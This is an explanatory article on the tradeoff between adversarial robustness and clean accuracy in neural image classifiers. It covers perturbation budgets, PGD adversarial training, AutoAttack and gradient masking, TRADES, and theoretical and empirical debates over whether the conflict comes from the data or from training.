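# The tradeoff between adversarial robustness and clean accuracy in neural classifiers, and what it means for model updates

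## Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and the training that balances them

A classifier is a program that assigns each input one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck" for a photograph. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly to make the classifier get it wrong. The change is often too faint for a person to notice. Neural networks, the models behind most image classifiers, are highly vulnerable to these changes. Researchers can train a network to resist them, but it then usually makes more mistakes on ordinary pictures, which is called the tradeoff between adversarial robustness and accuracy.

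Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, such as airplanes, frogs and ships. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, lists an ordinary network that labels 94.78% of the CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly. The network's accuracy falls to zero when an attacker is allowed to alter the pictures within the usual limit.

### The attacker's budget

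A claim of robustness means little until someone says how large a change the attacker may make. That limit is the perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), and measuring it takes a norm, which is a rule for turning a long list of small changes into a single size. Write δ for the list of changes to a picture, with one entry for each number in the image file. Two norms dominate the field:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \qquad\qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

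The ℓ∞ norm (say "l-infinity") is the largest single change. The ℓ2 norm is the ordinary straight-line length of the whole list.

An image file typically stores each pixel as three whole numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue, and researchers rescale these to run from 0 to 1. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 therefore lets the attacker raise or lower each stored number by at most 8, about 3% of the range, so a red value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128. The attacker can change all the numbers at once, and a CIFAR-10 image, 32 pixels on a side, has 3,072 of them.

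An ℓ2 budget limits the combined size of all the changes to an image, measured as their Euclidean length. For a CIFAR-10 image, a budget of 0.5 lets an attacker change every number by about 2.3/255, or change one colour value of one pixel by half its range. Changing every number by 8/255 would give an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, more than three times that budget. A value such as ε = 0.5 therefore can't be interpreted without knowing which norm it uses.

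These thresholds are conventions. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) describe them in *RobustBench*, the paper behind the leaderboard, as small enough that the true label should stay the same for every image within the threshold. The authors also assume a white-box attacker, who knows the whole model, including its weights.

Clean accuracy, also called standard accuracy, is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it labels correctly under every change within the budget. The budget also permits leaving the input unchanged, so robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy.

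### Training on worst-case inputs

Ordinary training starts from a loss, L(θ, x, y), a number that is small when a network with weights θ gives the correct label y a high probability on input x. The aim is to find the weights with the lowest average loss over the distribution D from which the examples come:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[L(\theta, x, y)\big]$$

In practice, a computer processes the training pictures in batches. For each batch, it computes the gradient, which gives the direction in which the loss changes fastest, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss.

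Nothing in that objective concerns the pictures that lie close to x. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, placed an attacker inside the average:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

For fixed weights, the inner maximization finds the permitted change to the input that causes the highest loss. The outer minimization finds weights that keep this worst-case loss low. Adversarial training solves this problem approximately.

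The approximation comes from projected gradient descent, or PGD, which searches for the damaging change in small steps. One training step in the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues, with numbers on the 0–255 scale and a budget of 8, goes like this:

1. Take a batch of labelled pictures and shift each one to a random point within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture, leaving the weights alone. Its sign shows, for each colour value, whether raising or lowering that value makes the loss worse.
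3. Move every value by 2 in the worse direction, then pull back any value that has strayed more than 8 from the original. The pulling back is the "projection".
4. Do steps 2 and 3 seven times in all.
5. Compute the loss on the altered pictures, with their original correct labels, and update the weights to reduce it.

In symbols, each move is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

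where α is the step size, S is the set of permitted changes and Π is the projection. (The search climbs the loss. The "descent" in the name refers to the loss with its sign reversed.)

Adversarial training has to run the attack again for every batch, because adversarial examples made against earlier weights are of little use once the weights have changed. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate that a training step with a 10-step attack takes nine times as much compute as a normal one. An attack with a single large step would take less, but when Mądry and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks that way at this perturbation budget, the networks adapted to the one-step attack and had no resistance to PGD.

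Updating the weights at the altered picture might not reduce the worst-case loss, since a different alteration could become the new worst case. Danskin's theorem shows that, for smooth functions, a small step against the gradient at the worst-case input does reduce the maximum loss. Neural networks break the theorem's assumptions because they have kinks and PGD finds only approximate maxima, so the evidence for the method is mostly experimental. Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures and found that the final losses were tightly bunched, with no outliers, so one run of PGD is probably about as damaging as another. The loss on adversarial examples also fell steadily during training.

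With ordinary training, their wide network reached 95.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 but had almost no adversarial robustness. Adversarial training lowered its accuracy on clean pictures by about eight points, to 87.3%, but allowed it to reach 45.8% against a 20-step PGD attack.

### Why measured robustness is an upper bound

That 45.8% depends on the attack. The same network scored 56.1% against a one-step attack and 50.0% against seven steps of PGD. A successful attack proves that the network is not robust on that picture, but when an attack fails, some other permitted change may still work. Accuracy measured with attacks is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

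Computing exact robust accuracy is infeasible for large networks. Croce and colleagues point out that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, meaning that no efficient general method is known. Certification methods give a lower bound by proving, for each image, that no permitted change can succeed. This bound is often far below the true figure unless certification was part of the training. For one small network on RobustBench, certification proves a robust accuracy of at least 32.24% and attacks show that it is at most 32.64%, but the network's clean accuracy is only 44.73%.

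For most models the bound is loose to an unknown degree, and it can be very loose when the gradient gives an attack no useful information, a problem called gradient masking. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, describe how simply multiplying all of a network's output scores by a large constant can cause it. Every decision stays the same, but the probability of the chosen label gets so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient of cross-entropy, the usual loss, to zero. PGD then has no direction to follow, so the network looks robust. One published model in their tests kept 89.48% accuracy against an attack that used the cross-entropy loss and 0.00% against one that used a different loss.

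Croce and Hein responded with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that the user doesn't need to tune. Two are versions of PGD that start with big steps and halve the step size when progress stalls. One of these uses cross-entropy loss, and the other uses a loss that divides one gap between output scores by another, so that any constant multiplying the scores cancels out. The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change that flips the label. The last, Square Attack, tries random changes and keeps those that help. Because it uses no gradients, it is valuable against gradient masking. An image counts as robust only if it survives all four attacks. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models without random components and found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but one. For 13 of them, the drop was more than 10 percentage points.

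Croce and colleagues built RobustBench around AutoAttack, which *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (September 2026) still describes as the benchmark's standard tool. RobustBench fixes the perturbation budgets at 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2 for CIFAR-10, and at 4/255 in ℓ∞ for ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection. Each entry records clean accuracy, accuracy under AutoAttack, architecture, publication venue and whether the training used extra data. The benchmark excludes models that have zero gradients by construction, behave randomly, or run an optimisation loop to make each prediction, because such designs often defeat the standard attacks without being much more robust.

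A separate column lists the best known robust accuracy, for cases where someone has found a stronger attack than AutoAttack. The MeanSparse model scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would put it first on the CIFAR-10 list, but an attack adapted to its design lowered its accuracy to 73.10%, so RobustBench ranks it second. AutoAttack also raises a warning when Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the reduction from gradient-based attacks, which suggests gradient masking. For the model that prompted the warning, extra runs of Square Attack cut robust accuracy from 18.50% to 7.40%.

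### TRADES: a weight on robustness

The min-max objective uses only altered inputs, so it has no separate term for accuracy on clean pictures. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) introduced TRADES, a method that separates clean accuracy from robustness and puts an adjustable weight between them.

It rests on a piece of bookkeeping. Take a classifier with two labels, y = +1 or −1, which computes a score f(x) and answers with the score's sign. Its natural error is the probability of getting an unaltered input wrong, and its robust error is the probability that some input within distance ε of x gets the wrong answer. There are only two ways for x to add to the robust error. Either the classifier already gets x wrong, or it gets x right but x lies within ε of the decision boundary, the line where the answer flips. Zhang and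 colleagues call the probability of that last case the boundary error, and since the cases cannot overlap,

$$R_{\text{rob}}(f) = R_{\text{nat}}(f) + R_{\text{bdy}}(f)$$

Lowering either natural error or robust error can raise the other. One illustration is a line cut into stripes of width ε, with labels that alternate from stripe to stripe. A classifier that follows the stripes perfectly has natural error 0 but robust error 1, because an attacker who can move a point by ε can always reach a stripe with the opposite label. If a classifier always answers "positive", its natural and robust errors are both ½, since it is wrong half the time and no attacker can change its answer.

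Counting errors gives a function made of flat steps, useless for gradient descent. TRADES therefore swaps each count for a surrogate loss φ, a sloped function that is large when its argument is negative. One example is the hinge loss, φ(a) = max(1 − a, 0). The objective becomes

$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\,\phi\big(f(x)\,y\big) + \max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon} \phi\big(f(x)\,f(x')/\lambda\big)\Big]$$

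The product f(x)y is positive when the classifier is right, so the term containing it rewards accuracy. The product f(x)f(x′) is negative when the altered input x′ falls on the other side of the boundary from x, so the term containing it rewards stability and pushes the boundary away from the data. Zhang and colleagues proved that, for the hinge loss, the amount by which robust error exceeds the lowest possible natural error is at most the excess surrogate loss on clean inputs plus the stability term. They also showed that no bound of this kind can be tighter across all data distributions and classifiers.

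With more than two labels, the version people actually train is

$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\,\mathcal{L}\big(f(x), y\big) + \frac{1}{\lambda}\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(f(x), f(x')\big)\Big]$$

Here f(x) is the network's full list of label probabilities, and 1/λ, which later papers write as β, is the weight on robustness. In most current code the stability term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. Training still alternates between running PGD and updating the network's weights, but PGD now searches for the altered picture whose prediction differs most from the prediction on the original. This search doesn't use the true label, so the stability term can also be computed on unlabelled pictures.

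Zhang and colleagues trained a small network, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 with different weights on the robustness term of the loss. They used an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031 (just under 8/255) and tested the network with 20-step PGD.

| Weight 1/λ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 0.4 | 87.91% | 41.50% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

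As the weight increases, each additional point of robust accuracy comes with a larger loss of clean accuracy. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 lowers clean accuracy by 4.3 points and raises robust accuracy by about 18. Raising it from 1 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by another 5.3 points but raises robust accuracy by only 6. The tradeoff nearly disappears on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that is much easier to classify. Over the same range of weights, with a budget of 0.1, clean accuracy there fell only from 99.41% to 99.16%. A larger network did better on CIFAR-10, with 88.64% clean and 49.14% robust accuracy at a weight of 1, and 84.92% and 56.61% at a weight of 6.

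These 2019 figures come from an attack of the same year and somewhat overstate the models' robustness. When later tested with AutoAttack, the larger network at weight 6 scored 53.08%. The low-weight rows are more doubtful. In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) compared two training runs at weight 3 that differed only in their random seed, using CIFAR-100, a hundred-class relative of CIFAR-10. The runs scored 24.4% and 28.7% under 10-step PGD, but 20.3% and 10.4% under AutoAttack, so the run that had looked better was about half as robust as the other. At weight 1, every run they tried showed signs of gradient masking. Some of the robustness that the top rows of the table show for little loss of clean accuracy may not be real, though CIFAR-10 is less prone to the problem.

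TRADES is still in use. Bartoldson and colleagues used it, with a weight of 5, to train the model that tops the CIFAR-10 leaderboard. They used a much larger network and 300 million synthetic images, and the model reaches 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy. Robust models still tend to be less accurate on clean inputs, however. Across four benchmark tracks, *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) found that they were on average 3.5 to 17.5 points less accurate on these inputs than ordinary models of the same or a similar architecture.

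Adversarial training trains a network on altered versions of its training data, chosen to be the hardest for it to classify. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) found in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that this can improve clean accuracy when training data are scarce, but lowers it with the full dataset. The drop could come from the data, the training or the size of the perturbation budget. The tradeoff also matters for models that are replaced repeatedly, because a new version can fail on inputs that the old one handled, and the easiest way to regain clean accuracy may be to give up some robustness.

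## The view that the conflict lies in the data

Tsipras and colleagues trace the lost accuracy to the data. Some of the information that separates one class from another is so faint that an attacker can reverse it with a small change to the input. A classifier has to ignore this information to be robust, and it then makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs. If real data are like that, more examples and better training won't remove the tradeoff, because the best classifier for clean inputs differs from the best one for attacked inputs.

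### One reliable feature and many weak ones

To prove that such a conflict can exist, Tsipras and colleagues invented a simple source of data. Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and d + 1 numbers, its features:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p\end{cases} \qquad\qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal N(\eta y,\, 1)$$

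The first feature agrees with the label with probability p, which is at least ½. Each of the other d features is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and a mean of η times the label. Suitable example values are p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03. Because η is small, each of these d features is almost useless by itself, and its sign matches the label only 51.2% of the time.

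Together, though, the weak features are excellent. Averaging d independent draws keeps the mean at ηy but shrinks the standard deviation from 1 to 1/√d. The sign of the average therefore matches the label with probability

$$\Pr\big[\mathcal N(\eta,\, 1/d) > 0\big] = \Phi(\eta\sqrt d)$$

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies less than z standard deviations above its mean. If η is at least 3/√d, as it is in the example, the mean is at least three standard deviations from zero, and a classifier that goes by the sign of the average is right at least 99.8% of the time. It ignores the first feature and still beats it by almost five points.

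Suppose an attacker can change every feature by up to 2η. In the example this is 0.06, which is small compared with the features' typical size of about 1. The attacker subtracts 2ηy from each weak feature, which moves its mean from ηy to −ηy. The average then has the wrong sign at least 99.8% of the time.

The attack works because all 10,000 changes push the same way and move the average by the full 0.06. Random changes of +0.06 or −0.06 would mostly cancel out, moving it by about 0.0006. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a similar contrast for linear regression. The extra error shrinks towards zero as the number of features grows if a model has to resist most changes within the budget, but not if it has to resist the worst one.

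The first feature is much harder to attack. Its value is +1 or −1, so an attacker needs a budget of at least 1 to hide its sign. A classifier that uses only this feature has 95% clean accuracy, and its robust accuracy is also 95% for any attack budget below 1.

### Why no classifier can have both

Perhaps some clever combination of the first feature and the weak ones could do better. Tsipras and colleagues proved that none can do much better. On this distribution, any classifier with a clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most

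$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

against an ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 2η or more.

The proof needs only the attack just described, which shifts the weak features by 2η and leaves the first feature alone. On ordinary inputs, the weak features have a mean of η times the true label. The attack changes this mean to η times the wrong label, so the weak features have exactly the same distribution as those of an ordinary input from the other class. An attacked input with label +1 and a correct first feature therefore looks the same as an ordinary input with label −1 and a wrong first feature, and the classifier has to treat the two alike.

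Two numbers are then enough to describe what matters about a classifier. Let u be the probability that it answers against the weak features when the first feature agrees with them, and v the same probability when the first feature disagrees with them. Both are averaged over the two labels.

On ordinary inputs, an answer against the weak features is always an error. The first feature agrees with them with probability p, so

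$$\text{clean error} = p\,u + (1-p)\,v$$

On attacked inputs, an answer against the weak features is always correct. The first feature now *disagrees* with them with probability p, so

$$\text{accuracy under attack} = (1-p)\,u + p\,v$$

Multiply the clean error by p/(1−p):

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\times\text{clean error} = \frac{p^2}{1-p}\,u + p\,v \;\ge\; (1-p)\,u + p\,v$$

The inequality holds because p is at least ½, so p² is at least (1−p)². Accuracy under this attack is therefore at most p/(1−p) times the clean error, and the clean error is at most δ. Since the attack is within the adversary's budget, robust accuracy is also at most pδ/(1−p).

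With p = 0.95 the factor is 0.95/0.05 = 19. It comes from the inputs on which the first feature and the weak features disagree. These are 5% of ordinary inputs, where the weak features are right, and 95% of attacked inputs, where the first feature is right. A classifier that follows the first feature on these inputs misclassifies one ordinary input for every 19 attacked inputs it gets right. At 99% clean accuracy, robust accuracy can be at most 19%. At 96% it can be at most 76%, so an update that raised clean accuracy from 96% to 99% would lower the maximum robust accuracy by 57 points. At 95% clean accuracy the maximum is 95%, which a classifier using only the first feature reaches.

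The argument doesn't depend on the network, the training method or the number of examples, so it applies even to a classifier built with full knowledge of the distribution. *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) offers a general explanation, which is that a model's robust accuracy on one distribution can be read as its ordinary accuracy on another. In this case, the second distribution is the first with its weak features reversed, and no model can be very accurate on both.

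Tsipras and colleagues also analyzed training on this data distribution, using a linear classifier with the hinge loss and a penalty on large weights. They assumed that η is at least 4/√d and p is at most 0.975. Ordinary training gives a clean accuracy above 99% and a robust accuracy below 1%. Adversarial training sets the weight of every weak feature to zero and reaches an accuracy of p on both clean and attacked inputs. Clean accuracy drops here even though adversarial training finds the robust classifier it is meant to find.

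### Fragile features in real images

The theorem is about an invented distribution. It shows that a conflict can be inherent in data, and leaves open whether photographs have one.

Real networks behave somewhat as the theory predicts. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Tsipras and colleagues, ordinary training gave 92.20% clean accuracy, while adversarial training gave 89.64%, 86.54% and 79.57% at ℓ∞ budgets of 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. At the largest budget, making half of each batch clean images raised clean accuracy to 84.72% but lowered robust accuracy from 41.93% to 37.56%. However, an imperfect training method could produce the same pattern, so these results can't establish that the data are responsible.

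A linear classifier trained to distinguish handwritten fives from sevens offers a closer parallel. With ordinary training, it gave weight even to pixels barely correlated with the label. With adversarial training, it gave no weight to pixels whose correlation fell below a threshold set by the perturbation budget. When Tsipras and colleagues applied ordinary training to only the most strongly correlated pixels, the classifier was robust. As they added weaker pixels, its clean accuracy rose and its robustness fell.

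For photographs and deep networks, the main evidence comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With labels of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if some correlation survives the worst permitted change:

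$$\mathbb E\big[y\, f(x)\big] > 0 \qquad\qquad \mathbb E\Big[\inf_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y\, f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0$$

A feature that passes only the first test is useful but non-robust. In the invented distribution, the first feature has a correlation of 2p − 1 = 0.9 with the label, and an attack with a budget of 0.06 reduces that correlation to 0.84. A weak feature has a correlation of about 0.03, and the same attack changes it to −0.03.

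Nobody can list the features of a photograph in this way, so Ilyas and colleagues tested for non-robust ones indirectly, by relabelling pictures:

1. Train a standard network on the original pictures.
2. Give each training picture a new target class, either at random or by a fixed rule that sends each class to the next one.
3. Run PGD for 100 steps to alter the picture slightly until the standard network assigns it to the target class. For CIFAR-10 the ℓ2 budget was 0.5.
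4. Store the altered picture with the target class as its label. A picture that still looks like a dog may now have the label "cat".
5. Train a new network on these pictures in the ordinary way, and test it on the original, unaltered test pictures with their true labels.

To a person, the new training set is simply mislabelled. If the alterations were meaningless quirks of the first network, the second network should learn nothing of use about real cats and dogs. It learned a good deal:

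| Training set | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Relabelled at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Relabelled by the fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

(Restricted ImageNet groups some of ImageNet's classes into nine broad ones, such as "dog" and "insect".)

Guessing would give about 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Under random relabelling, the visible content of a picture has almost no connection with its new label, so the network must have learned mostly from the faint alterations. A little of the accuracy may come from robust features, since even a small alteration can shift them slightly towards the new class, but Ilyas and colleagues call this effect small. The fixed rule is a harder test because the visible content perfectly predicts the *wrong* class. A network that learned only from that content would label every real dog as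 the next class on the list, yet accuracy was 43.7%, well above chance.

Ilyas and colleagues also tried the reverse, removing fragile features from the data. For each training picture, they altered an unrelated picture until it produced nearly the same activations as the training picture in the last internal layer of an adversarially trained network. The altered picture then shared the training picture's features that the robust network used, but its other features were not systematically related to the label. Ordinary training on the altered pictures gave 85.40% clean accuracy and 21.85% robust accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, compared with 95.25% and 0% on the original pictures. When they used a standard network to make the alterations, clean accuracy was 87.68% and robust accuracy was again 0%. Adversarial training on the original pictures gave 90.83% clean accuracy and 70.90% robust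 accuracy. So the choice of features in the data matters, but it accounts for only part of what adversarial training achieves.

Not all adversarial examples exploit predictive features. Ilyas and colleagues mention that Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples from which a new network cannot learn to classify real pictures. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) repeats the relabelling experiment and calls such examples "adversarial bugs". They come from blind spots in one particular set of weights.

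The relabelling experiment is convincing evidence that photographs contain predictive but fragile features. The tradeoff also requires these features to indicate the correct label on some pictures where the robust features indicate the wrong one. In the invented distribution, the first feature indicates the wrong label 5% of the time, and only the weak features can correct those errors. If p were 1, the weak features would still be predictive and a relabelling experiment could still detect them, but a classifier could ignore them without losing accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues accept this, and describe a distribution on which ordinary training produces an accurate but fragile classifier, although a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust one exists and robust training finds it.

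People recognise photographs well and aren't fooled by faint changes, which may seem to contradict the data view. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people score lower than networks on some benchmarks, perhaps because networks use brittle features that people ignore. They add that even if a perfect classifier exists, current networks may depend on brittle features and lose accuracy when training removes them. That is plausible, but it abandons the strong form of the view, because if a perfect classifier exists, the data allow both accuracy and robustness, and the problem is that training doesn't find that classifier.

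### The lowest possible robust error

A more direct test is to calculate the lowest robust error that *any* classifier could achieve on a given set of data. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) shows how to do this for two classes.

Suppose a picture of a cat and a picture of a horse are no more than 2ε apart. An attacker with budget ε can turn both into the same picture, halfway between them. Whatever label the classifier gives that picture, it gets one of the two wrong. If 100 cats and 100 horses contain 20 such pairs, with no picture used twice, then every classifier makes at least 20 errors in 200, a robust error of 10%. Bhagoji and colleagues proved that the largest such set of pairs gives the exact minimum robust error, as long as the classifier can be any function.

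For whole distributions, with the two classes equally common, the rule becomes

$$\min_h R_{\text{rob}}(h) = \frac12\Big(1 - \min_{\pi}\Pr_{(x,x')\sim\pi}\big[\|x-x'\| > 2\varepsilon\big]\Big)$$

Here π is any way of pairing the inputs of one class with those of the other, and the inner minimum is the smallest possible share of pairs more than 2ε apart. This is an optimal-transport problem, which means finding the way to move one distribution onto another with the lowest total penalty. The penalty is 0 for a move of up to 2ε and 1 for any longer move. *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* (2019) contains a parallel proof.

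Bhagoji and colleagues solved the problem exactly for two normal distributions with opposite means and the same spread. Their solution shows that the conflict between robust and clean accuracy depends on a mismatch between how the attacker measures distance and how the data vary. If the features are independent with equal variance, an ℓ∞ attacker with budget ε can erase every feature whose mean is smaller than ε, but can only weaken the others. The best classifier therefore changes with the budget, and raising robust accuracy lowers clean accuracy. If the attacker's norm instead has the same shape as the spread of the data, one classifier is best at every budget and there is no tradeoff.

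The conflict should also fade as the budget shrinks. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026) shows that when the budget rises from zero to ε, the best decision region moves by at most a constant times ε if the original boundary is regular enough, and by at most a constant times √ε under weaker conditions. But the constant typically grows with the number of dimensions, so a small budget may still matter for images. In the invented distribution, when η is 3/√d, a budget of 6/√d is enough to reverse the weak features, and this budget falls towards zero as features are added.

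Bhagoji and colleagues applied their method to 2,000 real training images from each of two classes. For CIFAR-10 cats and horses, the minimum robust error against an ℓ∞ attacker stayed at zero up to a budget of about 0.2, or 51/255, more than six times the usual 8/255. *Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries* (2021) extends the method to cross-entropy loss and uses 5,000 images per class. For the same two classes, the minimum loss stayed at zero up to an ℓ2 budget of about 4.0, eight times the usual 0.5.

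With more than two classes, three or more pictures from different classes can all be altered into the same picture, which makes the minimum robust error much harder to calculate. Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification...*, found that these larger conflicts hardly change the minimum at small budgets. For all ten CIFAR-10 classes, it was zero at ℓ2 budgets of 1.0 and 2.0, while the best classifiers with certified robustness had errors of 60% and 80% at those budgets.

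A minimum of zero counts against the data view because it means that some function labels every one of these pictures correctly, with or without an attack. So accuracy and robustness don't conflict on the training pictures at the usual attack budgets.

The function might still do badly on new pictures, since it could be little more than a list of the training pictures with a small safe zone around each. According to the 2021 paper, the minimum rises as the number of images grows. The paper also reports that, for artificial normally distributed data, the gap between the minimum for a sample and the minimum for the full distribution widens with the number of dimensions. In a space with thousands of dimensions, sampled points tend to be far apart even when the distributions they come from overlap.

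In the invented distribution, for example, the true minimum robust error at a budget of 2η is 5%, because the attacker can shift the weak features of both classes to a mean of zero, leaving only the first feature to distinguish them. But with 10,000 weak features, two random examples almost always differ by more than 4 in at least one weak feature, and the attacker can close a gap of only 0.12. Anyone who drew a few thousand examples and looked for pairs within that gap would find none and report a minimum error of zero. A result of zero on CIFAR-10 therefore doesn't rule out an inherent conflict in the distribution that the pictures come from.

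In *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, Zhang and Sun (2024) tried to get around this by estimating the distribution. They started from the Bayes error, the error that even the best possible classifier makes because some inputs could belong to more than one class. In one of their examples, a photograph that looks like a cat could be the back of a dog. Requiring robustness in effect spreads each class over the neighbourhood of its inputs, which makes the classes overlap more and raises the Bayes error. For CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255, they calculated that certified robust accuracy can't exceed 67.49%, whatever the training method. The best certified result by 2023 was 62.84%.

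That ceiling is probably too low. The top model on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard keeps 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, a budget four times as large. Attacks give only an upper bound on robustness, so both figures could be correct, but only if AutoAttack misses successful changes on at least 6 of every 100 pictures. It seems more likely that the estimated classes overlap more than the real ones do, in which case the true ceiling for photographs is higher and still unknown.

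## The view that too little data and imperfect training cause the conflict

A rival view is that an accurate and robust classifier for photographs exists, but current training fails to find it. The training set may be too small, or the training method may produce a poor classifier even though better ones fit the data equally well. Either way, robust training should reduce clean accuracy less as data and methods improve.

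### How far apart the classes are

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured how close pictures from different classes come to one another in MNIST, CIFAR-10, Restricted ImageNet and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. For each picture, they measured the ℓ∞ distance to the nearest training picture with a different label. As in the work of Bhagoji and colleagues, the relevant distance is twice the attack budget.

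| Dataset | Twice the usual budget | Smallest distance between training pictures | Smallest distance from a test picture to a training picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.200 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

(Yang and colleagues left out a handful of bad examples, such as pictures that appear twice in Restricted ImageNet, once as a cat and once as a dog.)

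If the classes really are this far apart, a robust and perfectly accurate classifier is easy to write down. Suppose any two inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart, and let Xᵢ be the set of all inputs that belong to class i. Give each class the score

$$f_i(x) = \frac{1}{r}\,\mathrm{dist}(x, X_i)$$

and choose the class with the lowest score. An input from class y has a score of 0 for y and at least 2 for every other class. Moving the input by a distance s changes each score by at most s/r. An attacker with a budget below r therefore has to leave the correct score below 1 and all the others above 1, so the answer stays right. For CIFAR-10, r would be 0.106, more than three times the usual budget.

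These scores change slowly as the input moves. A function is Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the distance its input moves, and locally Lipschitz if this holds in some region around each point of interest. Yang and colleagues concluded that training should aim for networks that are locally Lipschitz around the data.

The argument's weak point is Xᵢ, which has to contain every possible picture of a cat or truck, including those nobody has taken. Yang and colleagues accept that they measured only the pictures in the datasets, but they expect close pairs to be rare elsewhere too. One of their own control experiments suggests that the measurements are not enough to support this. When they gave the CIFAR-10 pictures random labels, the smallest distance between differently labelled training pictures was still 0.125, twice what the argument needs. A perfectly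 accurate and robust classifier therefore exists for those random labels too, but nobody could learn one that works on new pictures.

Yang and colleagues also checked whether ordinary network designs can represent a suitable function by training networks with access to the test pictures. On CIFAR-10, the networks reached 100.00% clean accuracy and 99.99% robust accuracy at a budget of 0.031. The network design is therefore not an obstacle on these pictures. The difficulty is in learning a function from the training set that also works on the test set.

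### Robust networks that overfit

To see how smooth trained networks are, Yang and colleagues searched around each test picture for the steepest change in the network's output:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{\|x_i'-x_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\frac{\|f(x_i)-f(x_i')\|_1}{\|x_i-x_i'\|_\infty}$$

The numerator adds up the changes in all the outputs, and a lower average means a smoother network. On CIFAR-10, with a 10-step PGD attack for robust accuracy, they found:

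| Training method | Clean accuracy, training set | Clean accuracy, test set | Robust accuracy, test set | Steepness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100.00% | 93.81% | 0.00% | 426 |
| Gradient regularization | 94.90% | 80.74% | 21.32% | 29 |
| Adversarial training | 99.84% | 83.51% | 43.51% | 26 |
| TRADES, weight 1 | 99.76% | 84.96% | 43.66% | 28 |
| TRADES, weight 6 | 98.93% | 84.46% | 48.58% | 13 |

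The most robust networks are also the smoothest, as the theory predicts, but smoothness alone isn't enough for high robust or clean accuracy. Gradient regularization, which penalizes steep changes in the loss around each training image, produced a network about as smooth as adversarial training did, but with half the robust accuracy and lower clean accuracy.

The first two columns are more informative. Adversarial training reached almost perfect clean accuracy on the training pictures and 93.45% accuracy on them under attack, so there was hardly any tradeoff on those pictures. The tradeoff appeared on new pictures, where clean accuracy was 16 points lower than on the training pictures, compared with 6 points lower for ordinary training, and robust accuracy was 50 points lower.

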